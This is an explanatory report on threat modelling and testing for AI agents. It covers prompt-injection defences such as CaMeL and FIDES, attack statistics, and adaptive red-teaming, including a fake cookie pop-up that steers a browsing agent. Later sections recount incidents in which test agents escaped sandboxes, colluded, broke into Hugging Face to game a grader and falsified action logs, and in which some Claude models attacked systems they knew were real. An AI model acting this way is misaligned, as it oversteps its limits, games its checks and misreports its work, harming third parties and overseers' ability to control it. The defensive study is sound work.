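4. The interpreter stores the value in a variable and passes it to the next step, subject to any access rules. The planning model never sees it.

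CaMeL assumes the user is trusted, so the shop could not use a customer's email as the request. It would have to write its own request, such as "answer this delivery question", and treat the email as data. The program might extract an order number, look up that order under the sender's verified identity, and send the order's status to the sender. If the email asks for the last ten orders, the program won't fetch them because it has no step for doing so.

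CaMeL therefore prevents injected text from adding new actions, but the text can still influence the values used in the planned actions. An email could cause the quarantined model to return another customer's order number, and the program would look it up. The database's restriction to the sender's records is therefore still necessary.

Foerster and colleagues demonstrate a more elaborate version, which they call branch steering. Programs for web browsing usually include a step for closing cookie pop-ups. The researchers put a fake pop-up inside an advertisement, and the agent, following its plan, clicked on it and went to the attacker's site. They tested two extra checks, comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but the attacks could get past both. They had left out CaMeL's access rules because those rules need actions with a clear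 meaning, which a click at some point on a screen lacks.

CaMeL reduces task completion much more for some kinds of work than for others. *ATrust* tested it on AgentDojo with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an old and fairly small model. With CaMeL, average task completion during attacks fell from 61.5% to 37.0%. Without attacks, it fell from 62.5% to 56.3% in banking, but from 55% to 5% in travel. These figures may not show CaMeL at its best, since *ATrust* proposes a different defence.

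For computer use, Foerster and colleagues report keeping up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. This means that with protection and five attempts at each task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62 of 109 tasks that it could do unprotected. It completed 31, or 28%, on a single attempt, which is the result most users would notice first.

### Information-flow control: labels on the data

Information-flow control attaches labels to data and checks them before each action. Costa and colleagues built an agent called FIDES that works this way. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists who may read it. When the agent derives something from several pieces of data, the result is untrusted if any piece is untrusted, and only people who may read every piece may read it.

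Suppose an injected email makes the shop's assistant put Ana's and Ben's records into one reply. The readers of the combined text are the overlap between the two lists:

> {Ana, shop} ∩ {Ben, shop} = {shop}

Neither customer is on the resulting list, so the system refuses to send the reply to either of them.

Two rules cover most actions. The agent may take a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced the decision, and it may send data only to people allowed to read it. Kolluri and colleagues let a message go out if it satisfies either rule. At the shop, Ana would still get an answer about her own parcel even though her email is untrusted, because she is allowed to read that information. An email could not trigger a refund, because a refund is consequential and the assistant would be acting on untrusted text.

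Applied strictly, this would make an agent nearly useless after its first email, since everything it did next would count as untrusted. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text in variables, much as CaMeL does, but it plans one step at a time and can open a variable when it needs to, which restricts its later actions. It can also query a quarantined model for a very short answer, such as yes or no. A policy may then allow the agent to act on that answer, because a single bit cannot carry an attacker's instructions.

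In Costa and colleagues' test with GPT-4o, the checks stopped every injection, while 152 succeeded when the agent had no protection. The checks removed the threat of planted text causing a forbidden action or disclosure. An attacker can still spoil permitted output, for example by making the quarantined model write an empty summary. Someone who can watch the agent's tool calls may also infer a little confidential information from their order. The checks depend on correct labels, so a forged sender address would defeat them, just as it defeats the database's restriction.

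The table gives the percentage of tasks that GPT-4o completed when nobody was attacking:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with label checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Average completion across the four environments falls from about 84% to 50% with FIDES. The 6.3% figure that Costa and colleagues highlight when they call the loss modest comes from a stronger model, o1, with the label checks switched off. It reflects the model's difficulty using the variables and excludes the tasks that the checks block.

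*SPA* (2026) more recently measured the effect of adding information-flow control to an agent that already writes its plan before reading outside data. Task completion fell from 53.0% to 29.0%, and successful attacks fell from four to none in 949 runs. Losing 24 points of task completion to stop four attacks looks like a poor trade-off for an assistant that drafts meeting notes. It might be reasonable for one that makes bank transfers, and all four attacks were in the banking tasks. The benchmark uses fixed attacks, so it can't show how many more would succeed if somebody designed attacks for the agent without information-flow control.

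### Meta's Rule of Two

CaMeL and FIDES both require substantial engineering. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a rule that a team can apply to a sketch. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change things or communicate with the outside world

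An agent that needs all three should not run without supervision, such as human approval. In Meta's example, an attacker emails a personal email agent and instructs it to forward the owner's inbox to the attacker. The designer can block the attack by having the agent accept mail only from trusted senders, which removes A, or by running it in a test environment without private data, which removes B. The designer can also restrict C by limiting new messages to trusted recipients or having a person check each draft.

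The shop's assistant has all three properties. It can't drop A, because its job is to handle strangers' emails. It could drop C by drafting replies for an employee to send, but that would bring back the 100 minutes a day. Restricting it to the sender's own records helps a lot with B, but the rule, taken literally, treats an agent with access to only a little private data the same as one that can read the whole customer table.

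The rule removes the complete path from a planted instruction, through private data or sensitive systems, to an outside effect. Meta says it does not cover the agent's own mistakes, spam or misinformation in replies. An agent without access to private data can still send spam, for example. Meta also acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning without reading it. It gives no figure for how many fewer tasks an agent completes under the rule, which would depend on the property the designer removed.

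### Whether a restricted agent is still worth having

People deploy agents to handle work that isn't specified in advance. If an agent has to plan before it reads, is not allowed to act on what it reads, and needs permission for the rest, a conventional program might do the job more cheaply. The measurements support this objection. Costa and colleagues found that many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. The label checks deliberately block most of these tasks because they cannot distinguish a legitimate instruction in an untrusted file from an injected one.

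Kolluri and colleagues reply that such comparisons use the wrong baseline. They put the loss from CaMeL, FIDES and similar designs at up to 30% of tasks on AgentDojo, but the unprotected agent in that comparison acts without asking for approval, which many products already require for consequential actions. The protected designs do better when measured by how many tasks an agent can finish without interrupting anybody. On this measure, with o3-mini, the ordinary agent finished 24.3% of tasks and FIDES 50.1%. PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the rules and tries to avoid breaking them, finished 59.1%.

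This is a good answer for a company that would otherwise check every action, but it does little for one that would have let the agent run freely. That company may well decide the protection isn't worth it. OpenAI warns that controls that obstruct legitimate work can lead people to use tools with less oversight.

PRUDENTIA also reduces the number of approvals by letting a person endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once, and the agent then does all ten without asking again. But if one of the jobs is malicious, that endorsement approves it too. Kolluri and colleagues leave to future work the design of a prompt that would help users notice this.

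Another reply is that better models will complete more tasks under these controls. FIDES completed 41% of travel tasks with GPT-4o and 68% with o1, which used the variables more competently. Foerster and colleagues likewise found that success depended mostly on the planning model. Most of the figures here come from older models, so current ones may lose fewer tasks, though a better planner cannot help when the rules forbid the task itself.

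This matters more for some kinds of work than others. Costa and colleagues counted the AgentDojo tasks in which the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. These made up 5% of the office tasks, but about 43% of the banking and Slack tasks. A team can make the same count for its own agent before choosing a design.

Most emails to the shop are about where a parcel is, and the assistant can answer them within tight limits. A refund pays out money based on what the customer writes. If five of the 200 daily emails are refund requests, the shop could give the assistant a tool that only proposes refunds and have an employee decide, since five a day are few enough to read properly. The entry in the record would change from "remove" to "reduce", and the residual risk would be that an employee believes a false story about a broken kettle.

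## Testing the threat model before release and revising it afterwards

Each entry in the shop's record names a test, but "request a test customer's address from another account" leaves the tester to choose what the email contains, what the assistant has already read when it arrives, and how many times to try. Two testers could choose differently and get opposite results. A repeatable test specifies the attacker, the entry point, the state of the system when the attack begins, the outcome that must not happen, and the criterion for passing.

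### Turning a threat into a test

*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of test a threat snapshot. A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the agent's code sends it the whole prompt again for each step. A tester can therefore save the prompt from just before the dangerous moment, insert an attack where an attacker could have put it, and call the model as often as necessary without running the rest of the agent.

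One of their examples, Clause AI, is a legal assistant that searches documents and can email clients. The table sets it beside a similar test for the online shop:

| Part of the test | Clause AI | The shop's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacker | Somebody who can get a document into public court filings | A stranger who can only send email |
| Entry point | A filing that the search step copies into the prompt | The body of the email |
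| State | A lawyer is researching witness testimony for an appeal | The assistant has the sender's own order in its prompt and is choosing its next step |
| Forbidden outcome | The assistant emails protected witness information to an outside address | The assistant requests another customer's record |
| Criterion | A score from 0 to 1 for how closely the email matches the one the attacker wanted | No such request in 300 runs |

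Scoring an attack needs as much thought as designing it. Clause AI's score is the average of two word-matching comparisons, one for the recipient and one for the text. An email that revealed a witness's identity in unexpected words could therefore score little more than 0.5, even though the attacker would have everything they wanted.

The shop should test the model alone and then the whole system. In the first test, it should count any request the model makes for another customer's record as a failure, even if the database would refuse it. The result shows how often the shop will depend on the database's restriction. Testing the whole system shows whether that restriction works. Bazinska and colleagues deliberately test only the model, so their scores don't account for permissions or for how likely a search is to retrieve the poisoned document.

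An attack with several steps becomes a chain of snapshots. In one example, a research agent reads the web and writes reports, and a trading agent places orders based on them. One snapshot tests whether a malicious web page can put a chosen sentence into a report, and the other tests whether such a sentence can make the trading agent buy. Both steps have to work, so the lower of the two scores is an upper bound on the risk from this route, as with the minimum rule in MATRA. Bazinska and colleagues also use the lower score, but they call it a lower bound on the risk because other routes could add to it.

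### What the benchmark found

To compare models, Bazinska and colleagues wrote snapshots for ten agents at three levels of defence. The weakest level has a few security instructions. The second has more detailed instructions and, where relevant, more harmless text around the attack. The third adds to the weakest level a check in which the same model acts as judge.

They then turned the snapshots into an online game. Players submitted 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The benchmark uses 210 of the most effective. Each agent faces 21 of these attacks five times at every level, for a total of 3,150 scored outputs per model.

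Among the 34 models tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were the hardest to attack. Reasoning before answering made most models more secure, but made two of the smallest less secure. Larger models were not clearly safer than smaller ones from the same family. More capable models tended to be more secure, although the two most capable ranked only 8th and 14th for security. Models with secret weights generally did better than those with public weights, but the companies that run them may add filters, so the results may not reflect the models alone.

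These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranking is of limited use now. The ranking also changed with the kind of attack, and that finding is more durable. The shop should therefore give more weight to results for attacks that arrive in outside text and trigger tools than to the overall score.

The strength of the attacks also mattered a lot. The 210 selected attacks scored 0.56 on average. Bazinska and colleagues removed the best attacks from the set they released publicly, and that set averaged 0.18. A team that tested with only the public set could easily think its assistant much safer than it is.

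### How many runs are enough

Because a model's outputs vary, a single pass is weak evidence. Suppose an attack has probability p of succeeding each time. It fails with probability 1 − p, and n independent tries all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If an attack has a 1% chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, an attacker who tries it 100 times has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99^100) of succeeding at least once. A tester who tried the attack once would almost certainly have recorded a pass.

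*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a 2025 post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), reports attack success rates for five malicious tasks in AgentDojo. The average rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had had a 57% chance of success on every task, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always have succeeded. The average reached only 80% because some tasks were much harder to trigger than others.

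A team should therefore apply the formula to one threat at a time. The tasks also differed in how much harm they would do, from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting the user's files. CAISI warns that a low success rate is not a reason to dismiss data theft.

Success was similarly uneven in a coding test that the AI company Anthropic reported for its model Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios, and without extra safeguards, 0.56% of attempts succeeded. If every scenario had been equally vulnerable, the attacker would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them. The attacker actually succeeded in 13, where the success rate averaged about 1.7%.

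Readers of developers' safety documents often cannot make this check. When VentureBeat compared documents from four developers in 2026, only Anthropic's showed how success rose with repeated attempts.

The shop hopes to see no successes at all, and then has to work out what a clean result rules out. If the true rate were p, the chance of n clean trials would be (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

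> (1 − p)^n = 0.05
>
> n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
>
> p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small

So 300 clean trials put the rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. Medical researchers use the same rule when nobody in a drug trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how thoroughly the trial checked for that side effect. The shop's test includes the database log for the same reason.

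A rate of 1% would give somebody who sends 100 emails a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Keeping that chance below 5% requires a rate below about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 clean trials to show. Dividing a test among several kinds of attack also weakens the result for each kind. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* applies the rule to subgroups of patients, and the shop can apply it to kinds of attack in the same way. If its 300 trials cover ten kinds equally, each kind gets 30 trials and a bound of about 10%.

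Repeating a test until it passes can also mislead the team. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure. If the team runs ten such tests, changing a few words in the prompt after each failed test without lowering the failure rate, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. The team should fix the number of trials in advance and record the failed tests along with the one that passed.

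An opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine argues that AI allows only statistical assurances of security, which is fair for the model but too broad for the whole system. If the database's restriction lets even one forbidden request through, the engineer has found a bug and doesn't need to estimate a failure rate.

### When the attacker adapts

Both formulas apply only to the kinds of attack in the sample. If the shop tests 300 emails based on published attacks, the 1% bound covers only emails like those. A real attacker can read the assistant's reply, see which wording came closest to working and write a better email. The probability p then rises with each try, and the shop can't tell how far from clean results on the old attacks.

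Researchers test defences with adaptive attacks, which they design with knowledge of the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used such attacks to break 12 published defences. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original evaluations of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

CAISI measured a similar jump in attack success rate for an unprotected model, an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for that model on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's banking, travel and Slack environments, so an attacker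 may not need to know much about the particular system.

Models have improved a great deal since then, so clean results are more common and easier to misread. In Anthropic's browser test of Claude Opus 5, no attack succeeded in any of 129 scenarios with its strongest safeguards on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* suggested that this might mean the problem was over. With ten attempts per scenario, the upper bound on the attack success rate would be about 0.2% if all 1,290 attempts were independent. But attempts at the same scenario probably tend to fail together. If only the 129 scenarios count as independent, the bound is about 2.3%. Either bound applies only to attacks like the ones the testers wrote.

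A public experiment with an email agent comes closer to the shop's situation. *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes giving an OpenClaw agent a secret file and inviting strangers to extract it by email. The agent used Claude Opus 4.6 and about fifteen lines of security instructions. Nobody got the secret in the first 4,000 emails, and it was still safe after 6,000 attempts, when Willison (2026) discussed the result.

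If the attempts had been independent, 6,000 failures would put the success rate below 0.05% by the 3/n rule, which is just what the shop needs against somebody who sends 100 emails. They were not independent, because after about 500 emails the agent wrote in its memory that it seemed to be facing a coordinated security exercise. It also began skipping emails that looked like attacks, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. A shop's assistant would have no such warning and would have to read every email. Most attackers tried a single message, but Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged twenty emails with the agent would be more dangerous. Willison was impressed, but still would not use such an agent where a successful injection could cause irreversible damage.

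Adaptive tests can also overstate the risk. Anthropic points out that its test attackers practise on the same scenarios used for scoring and get many attempts, while real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection each time they try. This objection is reasonable, but it applies less to the shop than to most targets, because anyone can become a customer and study the replies. In the coding test, the attacker had practised on earlier models, so even the 0.56% does not come from attacks adapted to Claude Opus 5.

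Before release, the shop could give two skilled testers the prompt, the filter's rules and a week to extract a test customer's address. It should record who they were, what they knew and how many attempts they made. If they fail, the shop can claim that these people failed under these conditions. That claim is less precise than "below 1%" but more relevant to the risk from a determined attacker. The fixed set of 300 emails is still useful for checking whether a later change has brought back an old weakness.

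### Logs and alarms

Once customers start using the assistant, the shop can learn from attacks that no tester thought of, provided it can trace each action to the email that led to it. For every email, the log should hold:

- the message's identifier and the verified sender
- the assembled prompt, with the source of each part
- the version of the model and its settings
- each tool call, the identity it ran under and the result
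- the reply

If a customer complains that a stranger knew her address, an engineer can search the log for the reply that contained it, then trace that reply to the email it answered and any stored note that influenced it. Because the log is also a new data store containing customers' correspondence, it belongs on the threat model's diagram, with its own limits on who can read and delete entries.

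The threat list tells the team which events deserve an alarm. For the shop, some of them might be:

| Threat | Event that sets off the alarm | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An email extracts another customer's address | The database refuses a request for a record that is not the sender's | Hold the sender's emails for an employee and add this one to the test set |
| A forged sender address passes the mail checks | The address for replies differs from the sender's | Hold the reply |
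| The assistant promises a refund in words | A reply mentions a refund that no employee has approved | Hold the reply |
| Long emails use up the model's budget | Spending in an hour passes a limit | Slow down replies and tell the engineer on duty |

The alarm for a refused request is especially useful. The database has prevented a leak, but the model has still made a request it should not have made. Without the alarm, the shop might not find out that its model was following strangers' instructions until after somebody had loosened the database restriction.

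Alarms can also limit how often an attacker tries. Suppose the shop holds a sender's mail after its filter has flagged three emails. If each of an attacker's emails has a 1% chance of succeeding and the filter flags every one, the attacker has about a 3% chance of success from that address, instead of 63% over 100 emails. The attacker can still open more addresses. One participant in Irarrázaval's experiment sent 20 variations in four minutes, which is easy to notice, but 20 emails from 20 addresses over a month would be much harder to connect.

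Monitoring can find behaviour too rare for a release test to catch reliably. Anthropic monitored its internal use of Claude Opus 5, including some test runs, and found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in less than 0.01% of the model's responses. Even if the rate were 0.01%, a test of 300 responses would have only about a 3% chance of including such an attempt.

### When to reopen the threat model

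The shop's record already lists a proposal to connect the assistant to the payment service as one event that should reopen the threat model. If the assistant gains a tool that proposes refunds, the team has to add the payment service to the diagram, go through the STRIDE questions for the new elements, and write a test for an email that tries to trigger a payment.

Switching to a new model leaves the diagram unchanged but makes the old test results unreliable. In Anthropic's coding test without safeguards, 0.31% of attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.45% against Claude Mythos 5. In the browser test, the figures were 0.93% and 29.7%. A team that had seen only the coding results could replace Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 without knowing that browser attacks succeed far more often against it.

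Changing a setting can matter as much. With reasoning switched on, attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded less often in the coding test (7.03% instead of 17.44%) but more often in the browser test (31.5% instead of 17.8%). So although Bazinska and colleagues found that reasoning usually improves security, a team that switches it on still needs to run the tests.

Newly published techniques are harder to keep up with because there are so many. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* suggests which ones to try first. The competition drew more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones, but not the other way round. If the shop uses a cheap model, it should immediately add any attack that has worked on one of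 the best models to its test set.

A team should review its threat model after an incident even when the main control has held. In Irarrázaval's experiment the secret stayed safe, but the flood of email and rapid requests led Google to suspend the agent's account, and it took three days to get it back. The first 4,000 emails also cost $200 in model fees. An online shop whose support agent was suspended this way would have lost its customer support for three days, even though no attacker had got past its defences. Its threat model would need an entry for losing the mailbox, and the shop would probably need a second way for customers to reach an employee.

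Outside reports can also reveal problems. According to Fortune (2026), the security firm Wiz told the creators of Moltbook, a site where AI agents read and build on one another's posts, about a breach in early 2026, and they quickly patched the vulnerabilities. A patch fixes the reported flaw, but revising the threat model would also mean identifying the assumption that had hidden the flaw and looking for other places where the team had relied on it.

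Anthropic's browser extension for Claude is a better-documented example of a product that changed after release, although the published figures concern its safeguards and not a written threat model. Anthropic released the extension as a preview and later added new safeguards. It then compared the old and new versions using an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts per environment. With Claude Opus 4.5, 8.0% of attacks succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with the original safeguards and 1.4% with the new ones. Each figure is based on about 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so the difference between 8.0% and 7.6% could easily be chance. A threat model that listed the original safeguards as a control would have needed correcting, because they did little or nothing to protect Opus 4.5 against this attacker.

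## Harm that needs no outside attacker

Most of the online shop's tests start with an attack on its assistant. A threat model built only around attackers leaves out harm that happens when everyone involved is honest. It also steers a team towards controls, such as filters for malicious text, that have nothing to detect in those cases.

A customer or employee may rely on a wrong answer. An assistant may make a mistake while doing something it has permission to do. A more capable agent may pursue its assigned task by means nobody authorised. These cases need different controls, so a team should list them separately.

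### Relying on a wrong answer

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a kettle, when the shop allows 30. She sends it back on day 45 and gets no refund. The exchange looks ordinary in the log and triggers no alert. The harm happens because she had good reason to believe the reply and no easy way to check it. The shop could reduce this risk by having conventional code copy the deadline from the returns policy into the reply, with a link to the policy.

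Over-reliance can also weaken a control. Suppose the assistant summarises refund requests for the employee who decides on them. If a summary describes a cracked kettle in a photo, the employee may not open the photo. The threat model would still list human approval as a control, although the employee is approving the assistant's account of the evidence. The shop can test this by putting 20 summaries with deliberate errors into the queue. If the employee catches only eight, human approval is a much weaker control than the threat model assumes.

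### One missing condition

Van hamme and colleagues scored both the theft of customer data from a booking platform and an accident on the same platform. In the accident, the developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings more than 90 days old. The agent writes a valid database command but omits the condition that a booking must be unpaid, so the database cancels every booking older than 90 days, including paid ones. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment software tries to issue refunds, and the revenue report is wrong.

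Two things have to happen for this harm to occur: the model writes a wrong command, and the database carries it out. There is no attacker whose skill the analyst could rate, so MATRA substitutes an estimate of how likely the error is. Van hamme and colleagues rate it as moderate and list no control that would lower it. They rate the other step as high because the agent can change the database freely. The impact is high, so the scores are:

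> Default: min(moderate, high) = moderate, and 2 × 3 = 6
>
> Read-only role: min(moderate, low) = low, and 1 × 3 = 3

A read-only role is a database account that can look up records but not change them. It prevents the damage no matter what caused the wrong command. But it also stops the agent from doing what the developer asked, since cancelling a booking changes a record. The role suits an agent that only answers questions about bookings.

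Van hamme and colleagues suggest that when an agent has to make changes, a person should confirm each one before it becomes permanent. The request should again show the effect. If only 40 of the 1,200 old bookings are unpaid, a developer who sees "cancel 1,200 bookings" might stop, but could easily overlook a missing condition in the command itself. Another option is to give the agent a fixed operation for cancelling unpaid bookings, with the condition written into conventional code.

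The impact rating behind the 6 is open to question. MATRA gives each outcome the highest impact rating that any threat source received. In the study, corrupted database records have a high impact when an attacker causes them but a moderate impact when an accident does. Using the moderate rating for the accident would lower the scores to 4 by default (2 × 2) and 2 with the read-only role (1 × 2). The role halves the risk either way, but the accident would rank lower on the developer's list. The lower rating is also debatable, because a customer whose paid booking disappears loses the same booking whether the cause was an accident or an attack.

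The controls that reduced the risk from a malicious customer don't help here, because the harm happens inside the database and no data has to leave it. Similar accidents have happened in practice. In 2024 the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris described an agent with SSH access that changed a computer's settings until the machine was unusable.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software weaknesses. During these tests, agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. No one had directed them to do so. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model that was never intended for release drove most of the activity.

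METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. About 700 of these joined the attack on Hugging Face, even though their chains of thought, the text a model writes while working through a task, often described the attack as outside their assignment.

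They appear to have wanted mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, so that they could make it accept a false solution. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not contain the check they were trying to get around, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI published a technical report on the same day, 26 August. Together with its blog post, it shows which assumptions failed and what OpenAI changed:

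| The tests relied on this | What happened | What OpenAI changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents without a direct internet connection could not reach the internet | They reached it through a shared internal service that had its own connection | Restrictions on indirect routes, with independent layers of network isolation |
| Agents on separate tasks could not affect one another | They exchanged messages and pooled their work | Isolation or replacement of shared services, and training to distrust unauthorised instructions |
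| An agent would stay within its task | Some accepted another agent's go-ahead as permission | Training that rewards an agent for reporting a broken task or stopping safely |
| Isolation made the usual safeguards unnecessary during tests | Nobody was monitoring the agents' chains of thought in these evaluations | Mandatory monitoring when OpenAI trains or evaluates its more capable models with tools |

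Another assumption was that people would respond effectively to early signs. In late May, one OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym evaluation but decided they did not need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the weaknesses it had found and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, because the repairs dealt only with particular routes and the agents were still looking for others.

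OpenAI has since begun defining which events its staff must escalate and who can stop a run. It expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm.

OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI improved that monitoring using what it had learned from the incident, which weakens the claim as evidence. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the safeguards or the planned changes, which were outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI. They spent six days on the premises and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the transcripts, though they describe these agents as often unreliable.

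The two reports also seem to conflict on whether agents tampered with records. Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, out of about 1,300, in which agents had falsified some of the recorded results of their actions. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The reports may cover different logs, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report before they published theirs. Either way, a team modelling threats from a capable agent should assume the agent might alter its log, and keep a copy outside its reach.

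California has since brought a civil suit over the incident. According to *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Sài Gòn Giải Phóng based on NBC News reporting, the state alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but disclosed only 27. The article does not report that a court has tested these allegations.

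### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its records of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The most serious case exposed several hundred rows of a company's production data.

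Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that ran the tests had left the connection open. The prompt also set no limits on where the model could look for its target. The missing limits would not have mattered much if everything within reach had been fictional, as Anthropic and its partner assumed.

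The three models involved behaved differently when they encountered evidence that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 eventually identified the system as real in all four of its runs, but never stopped the attack for that reason.
- Claude Mythos 5 noted that its action would be unacceptable on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.
- An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

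Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning that the models' aims were not the main problem. This fits the open connection, which the models could use without breaking anything, but it fits Opus 4.7's behaviour less well. Closing the connection would have prevented that model's attack, but it would not have changed what the model did once it had identified a real target. Anthropic also cautions that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, so the newest model's better behaviour may not mean much.

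Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on the day it found the first signs. It then planned to monitor test transcripts more closely and check its vendors more rigorously, and suggested that prompts should state which systems are in scope. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated, adds that Anthropic temporarily halted AI training and made organisational changes.

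The first review was incomplete. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic explains that it had used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts and that the agent had missed some. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This is a real case of the over-reliance described earlier, although Anthropic's use of an agent was understandable because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had a vast number of transcripts to search.

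Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity. This is encouraging, but four incidents are too few to estimate the detection rate well. If each detection is independent, a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47^4 ≈ 0.05). Anthropic could get a better estimate by planting several hundred realistic examples among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

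According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results. We can't calculate a rate from this count because nobody knows how many others went unnoticed or how many runs there were in total.

### From a route to severe harm to a capability threshold

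Companies that develop the most capable models use "threat model" in a narrower sense than the shop does. They mean a specific route by which a model could contribute to severe harm, either through misuse or by behaving in a way its developer did not intend. For a misuse route, the developer works out what currently stops people from completing it and what a model would have to be able to do to remove that obstacle. This ability becomes a capability threshold, and an evaluation estimates whether a model has reached it. If it has, the developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards.

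OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model has "High" capability if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and "Critical" capability if it could create unprecedented ones.

One obstacle to cyberattacks is that breaking into well-defended systems takes scarce skill and a lot of time. A model reaches High if it removes that obstacle, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI measures this ability with evaluations such as ExploitGym, and switches off the safeguards that normally block such work because they would hide how much the model can do.

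The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. This division makes sense for a threat model in which criminals misuse a released product, but the harm in July came from an unreleased model, during the kind of test meant to show which safeguards a release needs.

OpenAI now also sets thresholds for some of its internal controls. It requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates a model with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also requires this monitoring for all other use with tools of its Astra-class models, which it thought in August might have Critical cyber capability.

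Anthropic rewrote its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. One of the policy's misuse thresholds is whether a model would significantly help someone with basic technical training make a chemical or biological weapon. A developer can investigate this by giving one group of volunteers access to the model and another group only ordinary sources, then comparing how far each gets with a safe version of the task.

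The policy also relies on published Risk Reports, in which Anthropic explains how its models' capabilities, the threat models and its safeguards fit together. The August 2026 report's section "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" concerns routes to harm that need no malicious user. For these, the developer has to measure what a model can do and also estimate how often it would do it unprompted (its propensity) and what it could reach if it did.

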